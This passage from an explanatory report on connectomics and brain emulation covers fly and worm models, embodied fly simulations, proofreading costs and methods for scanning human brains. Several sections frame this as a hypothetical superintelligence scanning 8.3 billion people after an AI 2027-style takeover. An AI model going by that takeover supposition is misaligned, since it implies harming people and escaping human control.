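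Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, pointed out that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a connectome simulation as a twin of the wiring, run with assumed dynamics in a single state. A human scan could improve on the fly models by recording the size of each synapse and some of its receptors. Researchers would still have to work out how to convert those measurements into synaptic strengths, and the two-neuron example shows that small errors can sometimes have large effects.

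### Filling the gaps with training or recordings

Researchers can use knowledge of what a circuit is for to find the missing numbers. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron that help flies see motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers for a network of 45,669 neurons. They trained the network to detect movement in video clips, adjusting those numbers until it did this well. They used no recordings of real neurons in the training.

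The team compared the result with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the two families of neurons known to be sensitive to the direction of motion. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted the preference for light or dark correctly, but it predicted sensitivity to direction poorly.

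The method requires a task to train the model on, and a dead stranger's memories don't provide one. A modeller knows that the fly's visual system has to detect motion, but can't train a model to remember somebody's wedding without already knowing what happened there. Training could still help with abilities that people share, such as seeing or understanding speech.

Recordings of the living brain are another way to fill the gaps. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how many neurons one would have to record in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used one artificial network as the "brain" and gave a second network the same wiring but not the same neuron properties. They then fitted the second network to the activity of a few neurons in the first. The fitted network could predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, whereas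 a network without the wiring failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns it combines, and not on the number of neurons.

This is encouraging for large brains, provided that their activity is simple enough. But the study used simulated brains, two of them with real fly wiring, so the result still needs testing on living tissue. The method also can't help with anyone who died without being recorded.

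Researchers have recorded activity across almost the whole brain of a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish, but as of early 2025 they had not finished mapping its wiring. In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours, then tested how well models could use a few seconds or minutes of activity to predict the next half-minute. Most of the models did better than simple baselines such as each neuron's recent average, though there was plenty of room for improvement. None of them used wiring. The team had also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists were still correcting the traced neurons. The finished map will let researchers test whether knowing an animal's wiring improves predictions of its own activity.

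### Simulated flies with bodies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems drew a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Futurism reported that the underlying model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the one from the proboscis experiment by Shiu and colleagues, which involved no walking or simulated body.

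Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's vision model to an existing model of the fly's body. A fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the simulation uses a handful of them to set things like speed and turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal should affect the body, and described the visual activity as "decorative" because it barely influences what the simulated fly does. The work shows that a wiring-based brain model can select a few suitable behaviours through a hand-built interface, but the team wrote that it doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

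Lifelike movement is weak evidence in any case. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons. The team trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked very realistically. Only the translating network learned, so a random network could have worked just as well in place of the worm brain. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found similar shortcuts in the fly-brain demonstrations that spread online in September 2026. The fly in the title seemed to play a virtual-reality rhythm game, but it had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

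Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by training nothing and including a control. Their simulated flies had to find 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. With the real wiring, they reached 95 percent of the sources. With a scrambled version, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, they reached 18 percent. Flies that wandered at random reached 7 percent. The real wiring clearly accounted for much of the flies' success. However, the team had written the rules that linked odours to the brain and the brain to the legs, and those rules made some steering signals turn the fly the wrong way.

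### Learning the rules once, scanning everyone

The missing numbers are less of an obstacle to recording a whole population if they are mostly the same in everyone. A superintelligence could then learn the rules that link structure to function once, from animals, cultured neurons and a limited number of people, and apply them to 8.3 billion scans, so that only the scanning would have to be repeated for each person.

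There are good reasons to expect something like this, since people's neurons are made of much the same proteins and people probably differ far more in what they have learned. Lappalainen and colleagues' model uses two numbers for each type of neuron and one for each connection between types. If the same scheme worked for a human brain with 4,000 cell types, it would need at most about 16 million shared numbers, while one person has nearly ten million times as many synapses. The idea has also had a small test in flies. Minnick and colleagues took settings developed on one fly's connectome, applied them to another's, and got sensible feeding responses.

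Some of the rules describe how a neuron responds to its inputs now, and others describe how synapses change over hours, days and years. Most of the fly models leave out the rules for synaptic change. If an emulation's rules were accurate for neurons' responses but not for synaptic change, it might remember its past well but learn abnormally, and over time it could become less like the person it began as. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, can have a similar but milder effect, preventing new memories from forming without erasing old ones.

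The division fails wherever people differ in something that the rules don't account for. For instance, a neuron's excitability may depend on its history as well as its type, and rules based on type alone would give everyone the same value. Randi and colleagues found that responses between the same two neurons varied from worm to worm and from trial to trial, even though worms have very similar nervous systems. They suspect a mix of causes, including differences in wiring, gene expression and the animal's current state.

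Using average values could also cause more than a slight loss of accuracy, because the average of several working combinations may not work. When Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies of their network with identical wiring, the copies ended up with a variety of settings, but all performed the task fairly well. Real brains may also reach different settings as they develop, each balancing its excitability against its synaptic strengths.

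The division may also be harder in humans than work on flies suggests. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, while learning plays a bigger role in the mammalian cortex.

Better rules for predicting what a brain does could require more data about each person, such as the amounts of certain ion channels in each neuron. The scan would then have to measure those channels in everyone. Destructive scanning uses up the brain, so if the rules turn out to need a protein that the scan didn't record, nobody can go back and measure it. A superintelligence could start scanning before it finished its neuroscience, but it would have to know what to measure or keep the brains preserved until it did.

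### What validation would require

A model that matches recorded brain activity may still be wrong, since many different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want models to also predict what happens when someone interferes with the brain, and to produce the right behaviour in a body. They add that data on both brain structure and function from the same individual are very rare.

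In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) propose collecting such data in *C. elegans*. Researchers would stimulate and record neurons throughout a living worm, then map the same worm's wiring and molecules, and repeat this with many others. Existing maps of wiring, molecules and activity mostly come from different worms. To test a model built from the new data, researchers could delete an ion channel in the simulation, predict the effect, and compare the prediction with a real worm edited to lack that channel.

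Success in the worm would validate the rules only for worms. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Even with enough computing power, they expect to need to infer what some human neurons do from their connections and molecules.

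The most useful experiment for recording individuals would be a blind test. One group would teach mice different things and then preserve their brains. Another group, using only the scans and rules derived from other mice, would have to say which mouse had learned what. They would need to do better than a model with scrambled wiring and also better than a generic mouse model, which would already reproduce most of what any mouse does.

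A human version would have to test private memories that the modellers couldn't have found in messages or diaries. The volunteers would also need to vary in age, health, genetics and medication, since rules that work for healthy young adults could fail in an old brain or one with epilepsy. Some volunteers would have to be scanned without any recordings made while they were alive.

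## How far has brain mapping got, from the fruit fly to human cortex?

The fruit fly is still the most complex animal whose wiring anyone has mapped completely. Researchers have imaged about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human brain tissue, but they have corrected the software's tracing of only a small share of the neurons in those samples. These corrections have taken far more labour than the imaging, so recent progress depends mostly on automating them.

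### Turning images into a wiring diagram

The largest human sample, called H01, is a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach a damaged area beneath it. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. They fixed the tissue quickly, stained it with heavy metals, set it in resin and collected 5,019 slices with an average thickness of 33.9 nanometres. An electron microscope photographed every slice as a mosaic of overlapping tiles. The images of one slice, about 4.5 square millimetres in area, took up more than 300 gigabytes.

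Software then stitches the tiles together, stacks the slices and aligns them. Neighbouring slices don't line up exactly at first, so an axon in one may not sit directly above its continuation in the next. To correct this, the software compares small patches of adjacent slices, works out how far each patch has shifted, and warps one slice to fit the other.

Segmentation then divides the aligned stack into separate cells. Shapson-Coe and colleagues used a flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside a cell, spreads outwards until it has filled the cell, then starts again somewhere else. This first pass rarely joined two cells by mistake, but it left each neuron in many fragments. The software then took pairs of neighbouring fragments, filled outwards from each one separately, and joined the pair if the two results agreed.

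Two kinds of error remain after this. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so the neuron loses the synapses on the missing part. A merge error fuses two neurons and mixes up their connections. Setting the software to join fragments more readily reduces splits but adds merges. The H01 team tried both settings and corrected 104 neurons by hand. The version that joined fragments less readily needed an average of 504 split corrections and 257 merge corrections per neuron, and the other version needed 238 and 400. These counts exclude errors on dendritic spines.

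Proofreading means finding and correcting these mistakes, mostly by having people look through the images. Software can correct some automatically. For instance, if one end of an object looks like an axon and the other like a dendrite, the software can cut the object where the two probably touched.

Separate software finds the synapses. In the axons that the H01 team checked, it missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, and about 3 percent of its detections were false. It also mislabeled about one synapse in seven, marking excitatory ones as inhibitory or the reverse. Mislabeled synapses are easier to correct than missing ones, because the synapses a neuron forms onto other cells are usually all of one type, so the software can give them all the label that most of them received.

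### Why tiny error rates matter

An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. If the software has a probability *p* of making a mistake at each slice, and the mistakes are independent, it follows the whole millimetre correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^50,000. Some axons in a human brain run for 10 centimetres or more, which is at least 5 million slices.

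| Mistakes per slice | Chance of tracing 1 mm correctly | Chance of tracing 10 cm correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.95% | 95% |

Software that is right 99.99 percent of the time therefore loses nearly every axon within a millimetre. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes mistakes are independent, and real ones cluster where an axon is very thin or a slice is damaged. Branching makes mistakes more damaging, because a single false split near the cell body can cut off every branch beyond it.

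### Worms and flies

The 1986 connectome of *C. elegans* had about 10,000 synapses and was a composite of several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten worms, including both sexes and several stages of development. The connectome of a fruit fly larva followed in 2023, with about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses.

The adult fly was a much bigger job. The table compares the three large fly maps with the two largest pieces of mammalian cortex.

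| Map | Tissue covered | Neurons | Synapses | Voxel (nm) | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly brain, FlyWire (2024) | Whole brain, with 0.0175 mm³ of synapse-bearing tissue | 139,255 | 130 million | 4 × 4 × 40 | 33 person-years |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2025) | 0.082 mm³ | 166,691 | 312 million | 8 × 8 × 8 | 44 person-years |
| Female fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | Nearly the whole central nervous system | About 156,000 | Around 100 million | 4 × 4 × 45 | 38.6 person-years |
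| Mouse visual cortex, MICrONS (2025) | 0.93 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million | 4 × 4 × 40 | A small fraction of neurons |
| Human temporal cortex, H01 (2024) | 1.05 mm³ | 16,087 | 150 million | 4 × 4 × 33.9 | 104 neurons |

FlyWire began with 21 million images from Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Hundreds of scientists and many volunteers then spent about five years correcting the tracing. To check the result, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues proofread 826 finished neurons again (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). The two versions agreed closely, with a score of 99.2 percent by volume.

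But most of a neuron's volume is in its thick branches, and in flies most of the receiving sites of synapses are on thin twigs. The FlyWire team attached 94 percent of the sending sites to a proofread neuron, but only 45 percent of the receiving sites. Of the 130 million synapses the software detected, 54.5 million, or 42 percent, connect two proofread neurons.

The two newer maps have the same gap. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, imaged a male fly's brain and nerve cord with seven microscopes over 13 months. A preprint appeared in October 2025, and *Cell* published the work in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map includes essentially every neuron the team could trace, but only 40.1 percent of its synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. For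 *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) had 155 people proofread a map of a female fly's brain and cord over three and a half years. They identified the cells on both sides of 18 percent of its synapses.

A connectome is called "complete" when it contains nearly all the neurons, even if many synapses are missing. Fly researchers can tolerate the missing synapses because two connected neurons in a fly usually share several, so software can miss some and still find the connection. Dorkenwald and colleagues generally counted a connection only if it had at least five synapses, which removes most false connections.

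The same rule would discard most of the connections in human cortex. In H01, 96.5 percent of the connections the software found had only one synapse. That figure is too high, because broken axons make strong connections look weaker. But even when Shapson-Coe and colleagues proofread one axon and all its partners, 72 percent of the partners received just one synapse from it, so missing a single synapse in human cortex will often mean missing the whole connection.

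Fly researchers can also look for errors by comparing one animal's map with another's. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male fly's neurons to cell types in earlier maps, so a neuron with an odd shape stands out as a possible tracing mistake. This check works worst in the mushroom body, where flies store odour memories, because the main neurons there vary a lot between individuals. A human scan would have the same problem on a much larger scale wherever experience has shaped the wiring.

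### From a fish to pieces of cortex

The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished whole-brain connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had imaged several whole larval brains at synaptic resolution, with segmentation complete and proofreading under way. One of those brains is from the fish whose activity Lueckmann and colleagues recorded. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the cost of that project at more than $10 million since 2019 and says the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, describes proofreading as the most laborious part.

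The largest piece of mouse brain to be finely imaged and segmented is a block of visual cortex from the MICrONS project, which also recorded the block's activity while the mouse was alive. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* gives its dimensions as 870 by 1,300 by 820 micrometres. According to Nowinski, five microscopes ran almost continuously for nearly six months to image a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, producing more than two petabytes of data. The MICrONS block is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. It is large enough to hold all the dendrites of a typical cortical neuron, but many axons extend beyond its edges, and the map doesn't show where they go.

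H01 has about the same volume but a different shape, a slab about 3 millimetres long, 2 millimetres wide and 0.17 millimetres thick. The team oriented it so that they could follow many neurons up and down through the layers of the cortex, but anything running through the slab's thickness soon leaves it. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the first release of the data, which totalled 1.4 petabytes, three years before the paper appeared in *Science*.

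The H01 sample contains 57,180 cells, of which only 16,087 are neurons, but descriptions of it often confuse the two counts. Glia outnumber neurons two to one, and most of the remaining cells belong to blood vessels. Jaekl's figure of 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre is therefore much closer to H01's count of all cells. The synapse count is more reliable. At H01's synapse density, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would have about 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, although one piece of temporal cortex can't represent every region.

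H01 has slightly more synapses than the FlyWire fly brain, in about 60 times the volume. The fly's small neurons took years to proofread, and H01's are much larger. Shapson-Coe and colleagues considered proofreading all of H01 infeasible for a single laboratory and opened the data to volunteers instead. They corrected 104 neurons themselves, about 0.6 percent of the total.

The sample looked normal under a light microscope, but the patient's epilepsy, or the drugs she took for it, may also have altered the tissue in subtle ways. Its freshness is a bigger limitation for the question of recording whole populations. Surgeons took the sample from a living patient and the team preserved it quickly, so it is a poor guide to what a microscope would show in a brain left untreated for hours after death.

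### The cost of correcting a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall in about four decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

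These averages come from small animals with small neurons. Schons reports that proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. At 25 minutes each, FlyWire's 139,255 neurons would take about 29 years of full-time work, close to the team's estimate of 33. A mouse cortical neuron can take 40 hours or more. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at around 1,000 dollars per neuron. A human connectome, with 86 billion neurons, would cost about a billion dollars only if the price of the entire process fell to one cent per neuron.

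The biggest recent improvement is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research released in 2025. Like earlier software, it divides the images into fragments and proposes ways to join them. It then assesses whether each proposed neuron has a plausible shape, based on training with thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. A real axon is unlikely to turn into a dendrite or to branch in certain ways, so the system can reject many false joins that look correct in a small patch of the image.

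In a test on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. Its developers estimated that this would let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier projections for a whole mouse brain had assumed. Schons puts the new rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, which implies that the earlier projections assumed a rate of 800.

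That is a huge gain, but the human brain is so large that proofreading one at the new rate would still take about 18 billion hours, or nearly 9 million years of full-time work. At the old rate it would have taken about 750 million years. Only software that needs almost no human help could do this for even one person, let alone a population. Schons reports that many experts expect such software soon.

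In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach on the male fly. They trained a model on people's earlier corrections and found that it could provide 90 percent of the benefit of one proofreading procedure with a fifth of the work. They also used the model to attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which saved about four years of a proofreader's work but raised the share of completed connections by only 1.3 percentage points. Much of what remains to be attached in a fly map is tiny pieces with few synapses each.

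Both systems were trained on corrected examples. Researchers now have plenty from flies and mice, but the H01 team had corrected only 104 human neurons when it published. A system trained on mice may work well on human tissue, or it may need many more human examples, including some from old and diseased brains. A superintelligence could presumably train a better system, but it would still need a way to check that system's output. If the images don't contain enough information to tell which of two axons continues into the next slice, better software can only make the guess more accurate.

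E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, has tried to make the neurons themselves easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method fills each neuron with a combination of protein tags that serves as a barcode. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if there is a gap between them. E11 Bio estimates that PRISM has more than 750 times as many possible barcodes as earlier multicolour methods. But neurons have to make the tags themselves, so they must receive the genes for the tags while the brain is alive, and it would be too late to do this for the victims in *AI 2027*.

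### A whole mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping all of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, produce about 500 petabytes of data and cost 200 to 300 million dollars. Human proofreading would add 7 to 21 billion dollars. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

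The proofreading part of that estimate is already out of date. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain holds across the brain, proofreading would cost between 80 and 250 million dollars. This agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues, who say that the latest software cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. But PATHFINDER was tested on mouse cortex, and other regions may be harder because some contain much denser bundles of thin axons.

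Schons now sees a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for 100 million dollars, though the same essay gives a cost in the low hundreds of millions for the first one. The lower figure depends on PATHFINDER, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal its fine structure. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mammalian brain.

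Current projects are more modest. A US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a full connectome by 2033. In October 2026, The Transmitter reported on a $19 million effort led by Bock, who chose to build a service that images many smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment and request it, rather than pursue another record-breaking connectome. When the male fly map appeared in *Cell*, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* named the mouse, and eventually humans, as future targets.

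Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about 100 billion dollars and each later one tens of billions. These figures are simply the mouse connectome costs multiplied by a thousand. They assume that proofreading will be almost fully automatic and that errors won't become harder to control as axons get longer.

### The remaining gap

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres (1.2 million cubic millimetres) is about 1.1 million times larger than H01, which at 1.05 cubic millimetres is the largest piece that anyone has imaged and segmented at this level of detail. The gap in finished wiring is even wider, because people have proofread only a small part of H01. H01 is also only 0.17 millimetres thick, so it cannot show whether software could follow an axon from one side of a human brain to the other.

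## How would one human brain be scanned destructively?

To scan a human brain with today's standard method, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into slabs, stain the slabs with heavy metals, shave them into billions of slices and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Researchers have timed most of these steps, but only on small samples. One of today's fastest electron microscopes would take about 24,000 to 190,000 years to image a whole brain, depending on the voxel size. Other methods use visible light or X-rays, and some could turn out to be much faster.

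### From a whole brain to billions of slices

In laboratory animals, researchers usually fix the brain by perfusion, pumping fixative through the blood vessels as the animal dies. They then remove the brain and leave it in more fixative. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, 140 wide and 93 high, far too big for the later steps, so it would have to be cut into slabs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, slabs about 1 millimetre thick have given reliable results so far, and a human brain would make nearly 170 of them. Vibrating blades can cut such slabs very smoothly, but this gets harder as the brain gets larger. An axon running straight through the slabs for 10 centimetres would cross about 100 cuts, and software would have to find where it continues on the other side of each one.

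Unstained brain tissue has little contrast under an electron microscope. In *Photoemission electron microscopy for connectomics*, Wildenberg, Boergens and colleagues (2025) describe a typical staining recipe, which they used on slices of mouse brain 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres thick. They soaked the tissue in several rounds of osmium, uranium and lead compounds. Osmium binds to the fats in cell membranes, so the outlines of cells stand out. They then replaced the water with alcohol and the alcohol with liquid resin, which sets hard. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026) prepared human samples in a similar way for *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, and the resin alone took three days to harden. These steps are slow, but all the slabs could go through them at once.

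A diamond knife then shaves the hardened block into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them on tape. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) report in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that one system can collect more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. At that rate, about 0.16 cubic millimetres a day, one machine would need about 20,000 years to slice a human brain. Wider knives have reliably cut slices 3 millimetres square, and Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 machines using them could slice a human brain in 11.4 years. This would produce about 3.3 billion slices. Slices can fold, warp or tear, and losing one in a million would leave about 3,300 gaps in the neurons.

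Some microscopes avoid loose slices by imaging the surface of the block, removing a thin layer with a knife or a beam of ions, and imaging the fresh surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives equally fine detail in all three directions. But each layer is destroyed after it is imaged, whereas slices on tape can be imaged again. A newer approach combines the two methods by cutting slices up to 10,000 nanometres thick and then milling through each one. At that thickness, a human brain would need about 13 million slices instead of 3.3 billion.

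### Electron microscopy

In a scanning electron microscope, a narrow beam sweeps across the slice point by point while a detector measures the electrons that come off. The beam has to stay on each point for tens or hundreds of nanoseconds, because a shorter stay makes the image noisier. Multi-beam microscopes scan faster by splitting the beam into as many as 91 smaller ones, each scanning its own patch of the slice.

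The fastest instruments have 91 beams, each reading about 40 million voxels a second, for a total of 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts. But they often have to stop while the stage moves, the lenses refocus or an operator changes the sample. Zanichelli and colleagues put the average over round-the-clock operation at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, at most about 6 percent of the burst speed.

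The 1.2 × 10^21 voxels of a brain at 10 nanometres are more than twice the number of square millimetres on the surface of the Earth. At the upper end of the sustained range, one microscope would need

1.2 × 10^21 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels per second × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 190,000 years.

Doubling the width of each voxel to 20 nanometres cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight and reduces the time to about 24,000 microscope-years. But a 50-nanometre axon would then be only two and a half voxels wide. Collins and colleagues assume that tracing needs cubic voxels narrower than 18 nanometres, or pixels narrower than 13 nanometres on slices less than 46 nanometres thick. Scanning with 18-nanometre cubic voxels would take about 33,000 microscope-years, so 24,000 is probably a little optimistic.

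Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a published estimate that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, crediting it to the 2023 report behind Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*. That is 300,000 microscope-years, more than 1.5 times the 190,000 above. The two figures agree if the voxels are 10 nanometres wide and each microscope averages about 127 million voxels a second, which is within the sustained range.

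Actual projects have been slower. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex. Collins and colleagues calculate that the same microscope would need 1.05 million years to image a whole brain. The slower pace is partly due to H01's finer voxels, but the microscope still averaged only about 70 million voxels a second.

A transmission electron microscope could scan much faster for the same money. Its beam passes through the slice, and a camera records the whole field of view at once. A recent version steers the beam over nine neighbouring fields before the stage has to move. Collins and colleagues project that one such microscope would need about 333,000 years to scan a human brain, at voxels about as fine as H01's. It costs about 500,000 dollars, compared with 4 million for the multi-beam microscope that imaged H01. With 100 million dollars' worth of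 microscopes, the scan would take 1,667 years with the transmission design and 42,000 with the multi-beam one.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that without molecular labels, an electron microscope image of a synapse could fit many different responses, and that the synapse might even be silent.

### Faster ways to image the slices

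Photoemission electron microscopy, an old technique from surface physics, may be able to image brain slices much faster. Ultraviolet light knocks electrons out of the stained slice, and lenses project them onto a camera. Brighter light releases more electrons, which allows a shorter exposure.

Wildenberg and colleagues tested this on mouse brain slices. With a mercury lamp, they could see synapses at a resolution of 20 nanometres, but a typical image took hundreds of seconds. With a laser, they could make out the membranes of individual neurons in millisecond exposures, though at coarser resolution. A 10-megapixel camera taking such exposures back to back would record 10 billion voxels a second. The team has not yet combined the fine resolution with the high speed, but they believe it is possible because their heat calculations suggest that the slices could withstand over a hundred times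 more laser power.

One microscope running at a net 2 billion voxels a second is projected to image a cubic centimetre in 8.2 years, with 8-nanometre pixels and slices 30 nanometres thick. A human brain is 1,200 times larger, so it would take one microscope about 9,800 years. In the talk *Mapping the Brain's Wiring Diagram at Industrial Scale*, Kasthuri, one of the project's leaders, describes the technique as more than 300 times faster and cheaper than existing methods. The US National Institutes of Health has given the team 4.8 million dollars to test the technique against its rivals, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain*. Kevin Boergens, one of the researchers, thinks the technique might map a mouse brain in three years once it works properly.

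Software can speed up existing microscopes. In *ZoomSEM* (October 2026), Shou, Xiong and colleagues imaged the same pieces of mouse brain with pixels 4, 16, 32 and 64 nanometres wide, and trained a neural network to reconstruct the finest images from the coarser ones. The network also uses neighbouring slices, since most structures continue from one slice to the next. Including the network's running time, starting from 16-nanometre pixels was 10 times faster than imaging at 4 nanometres, and starting from 64-nanometre pixels was 29 times faster. The 64-nanometre images have 256 times fewer pixels, but the speedup is smaller because moving the stage and other steps take as long as before. A multi-beam microscope would probably gain less, since it already spends most of its time on such steps.

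At 16 nanometres the reconstructions closely matched the real images, down to the positions of vesicles. At 64 nanometres they showed the overall shapes of cells, with minor errors inside them. The team tested how well software could pick out structures in the reconstructed images, but not whether the resulting wiring diagram would be correct. The finest axons are narrower than a 64-nanometre pixel, so the network must infer their paths partly from what brain tissue usually looks like. That may be fine for studying typical circuits, but a record of one person depends on getting the unusual details right, and a network could replace those with plausible but wrong ones.

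### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes normally can't separate features less than about 250 nanometres apart, so expansion microscopy swells the tissue first. If the tissue swells to 16 times its original width, two features that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart.

McKenzie and colleagues applied the technique to brains from a tissue bank. They treated fixed sections 70 micrometres thick with chemicals that anchor proteins to a gel. They then formed the gel throughout the tissue and put it in water, where it swelled and pulled the proteins apart evenly. They embedded the swollen gel in a new one and repeated the process, which expanded the tissue 15 to 17.7 times in total. A fluorescent dye that sticks to all kinds of proteins made the cells visible, and antibodies labelled particular proteins.

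In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a method called LICONN to show that neurons can be traced in expanded tissue. In samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, they achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Tavakoli's team traced the neurons with the same kind of software and proofreading used for electron microscope images, and with similar accuracy. In the same images, the team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, as well as gap junctions, the direct channels that carry electrical signals between cells. They also trained software to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the general protein stain alone, which could reduce the number of labels a larger scan needs.

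LICONN is still very slow. Its microscope captured about 17 million voxels a second and took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 940,000 years to image a human brain. However, the team used a fairly inexpensive standard microscope, and faster ones could also image the expanded tissue.

The most promising of these are light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin layer of tissue from the side and photograph the whole layer at once. Collins and colleagues combined the measured speeds of three such microscopes with expansion methods from other laboratories, and calculated that scanning a human brain would take one microscope between 11,363 and 545,000 years. The fastest microscope photographs the top layers of the gel, dissolves them with ultraviolet light and then photographs the layers below. Its inventors used it on a mouse's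 olfactory bulb expanded to twice its width. It captured axons well but missed some dendrites and synapses. For the 11,363-year estimate, Collins and colleagues assumed that expanding the tissue by a factor of 4.5 would solve this, which nobody had shown.

An even faster light-sheet microscope is probably too coarse. Kording and colleagues estimate very roughly that it reads 10^11 voxels per dollar of running cost, a hundred times as many as a multi-beam electron microscope. But even with the tissue expanded 24-fold, each voxel would cover at least 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of the original.

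Expansion also makes the brain very hard to handle. At 24-fold expansion in each dimension, its volume grows nearly 14,000 times, so a human brain would become more than 16 cubic metres of soft gel. Technicians would have to cut it up before or after expansion, and no reliable method yet avoids the risk of damage along the cuts. The gel can also swell unevenly. When McKenzie and colleagues compared samples from the same brains, electron microscopy showed synapses in finer detail, while expansion let them label molecules.

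Labelling also has limits. One of the antibodies McKenzie and colleagues tried did not work, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best protocols distinguish about 20 proteins. Labelling more proteins generally requires more rounds of staining and imaging, each of which adds to the total time.

### X-rays

X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so a brain imaged with X-rays needs far fewer cuts than one imaged with electrons. The strongest beams come from synchrotrons, large ring-shaped machines in which fast electrons give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. A detector records the tissue's shadow from many angles, and a computer combines the shadows into a three-dimensional image.

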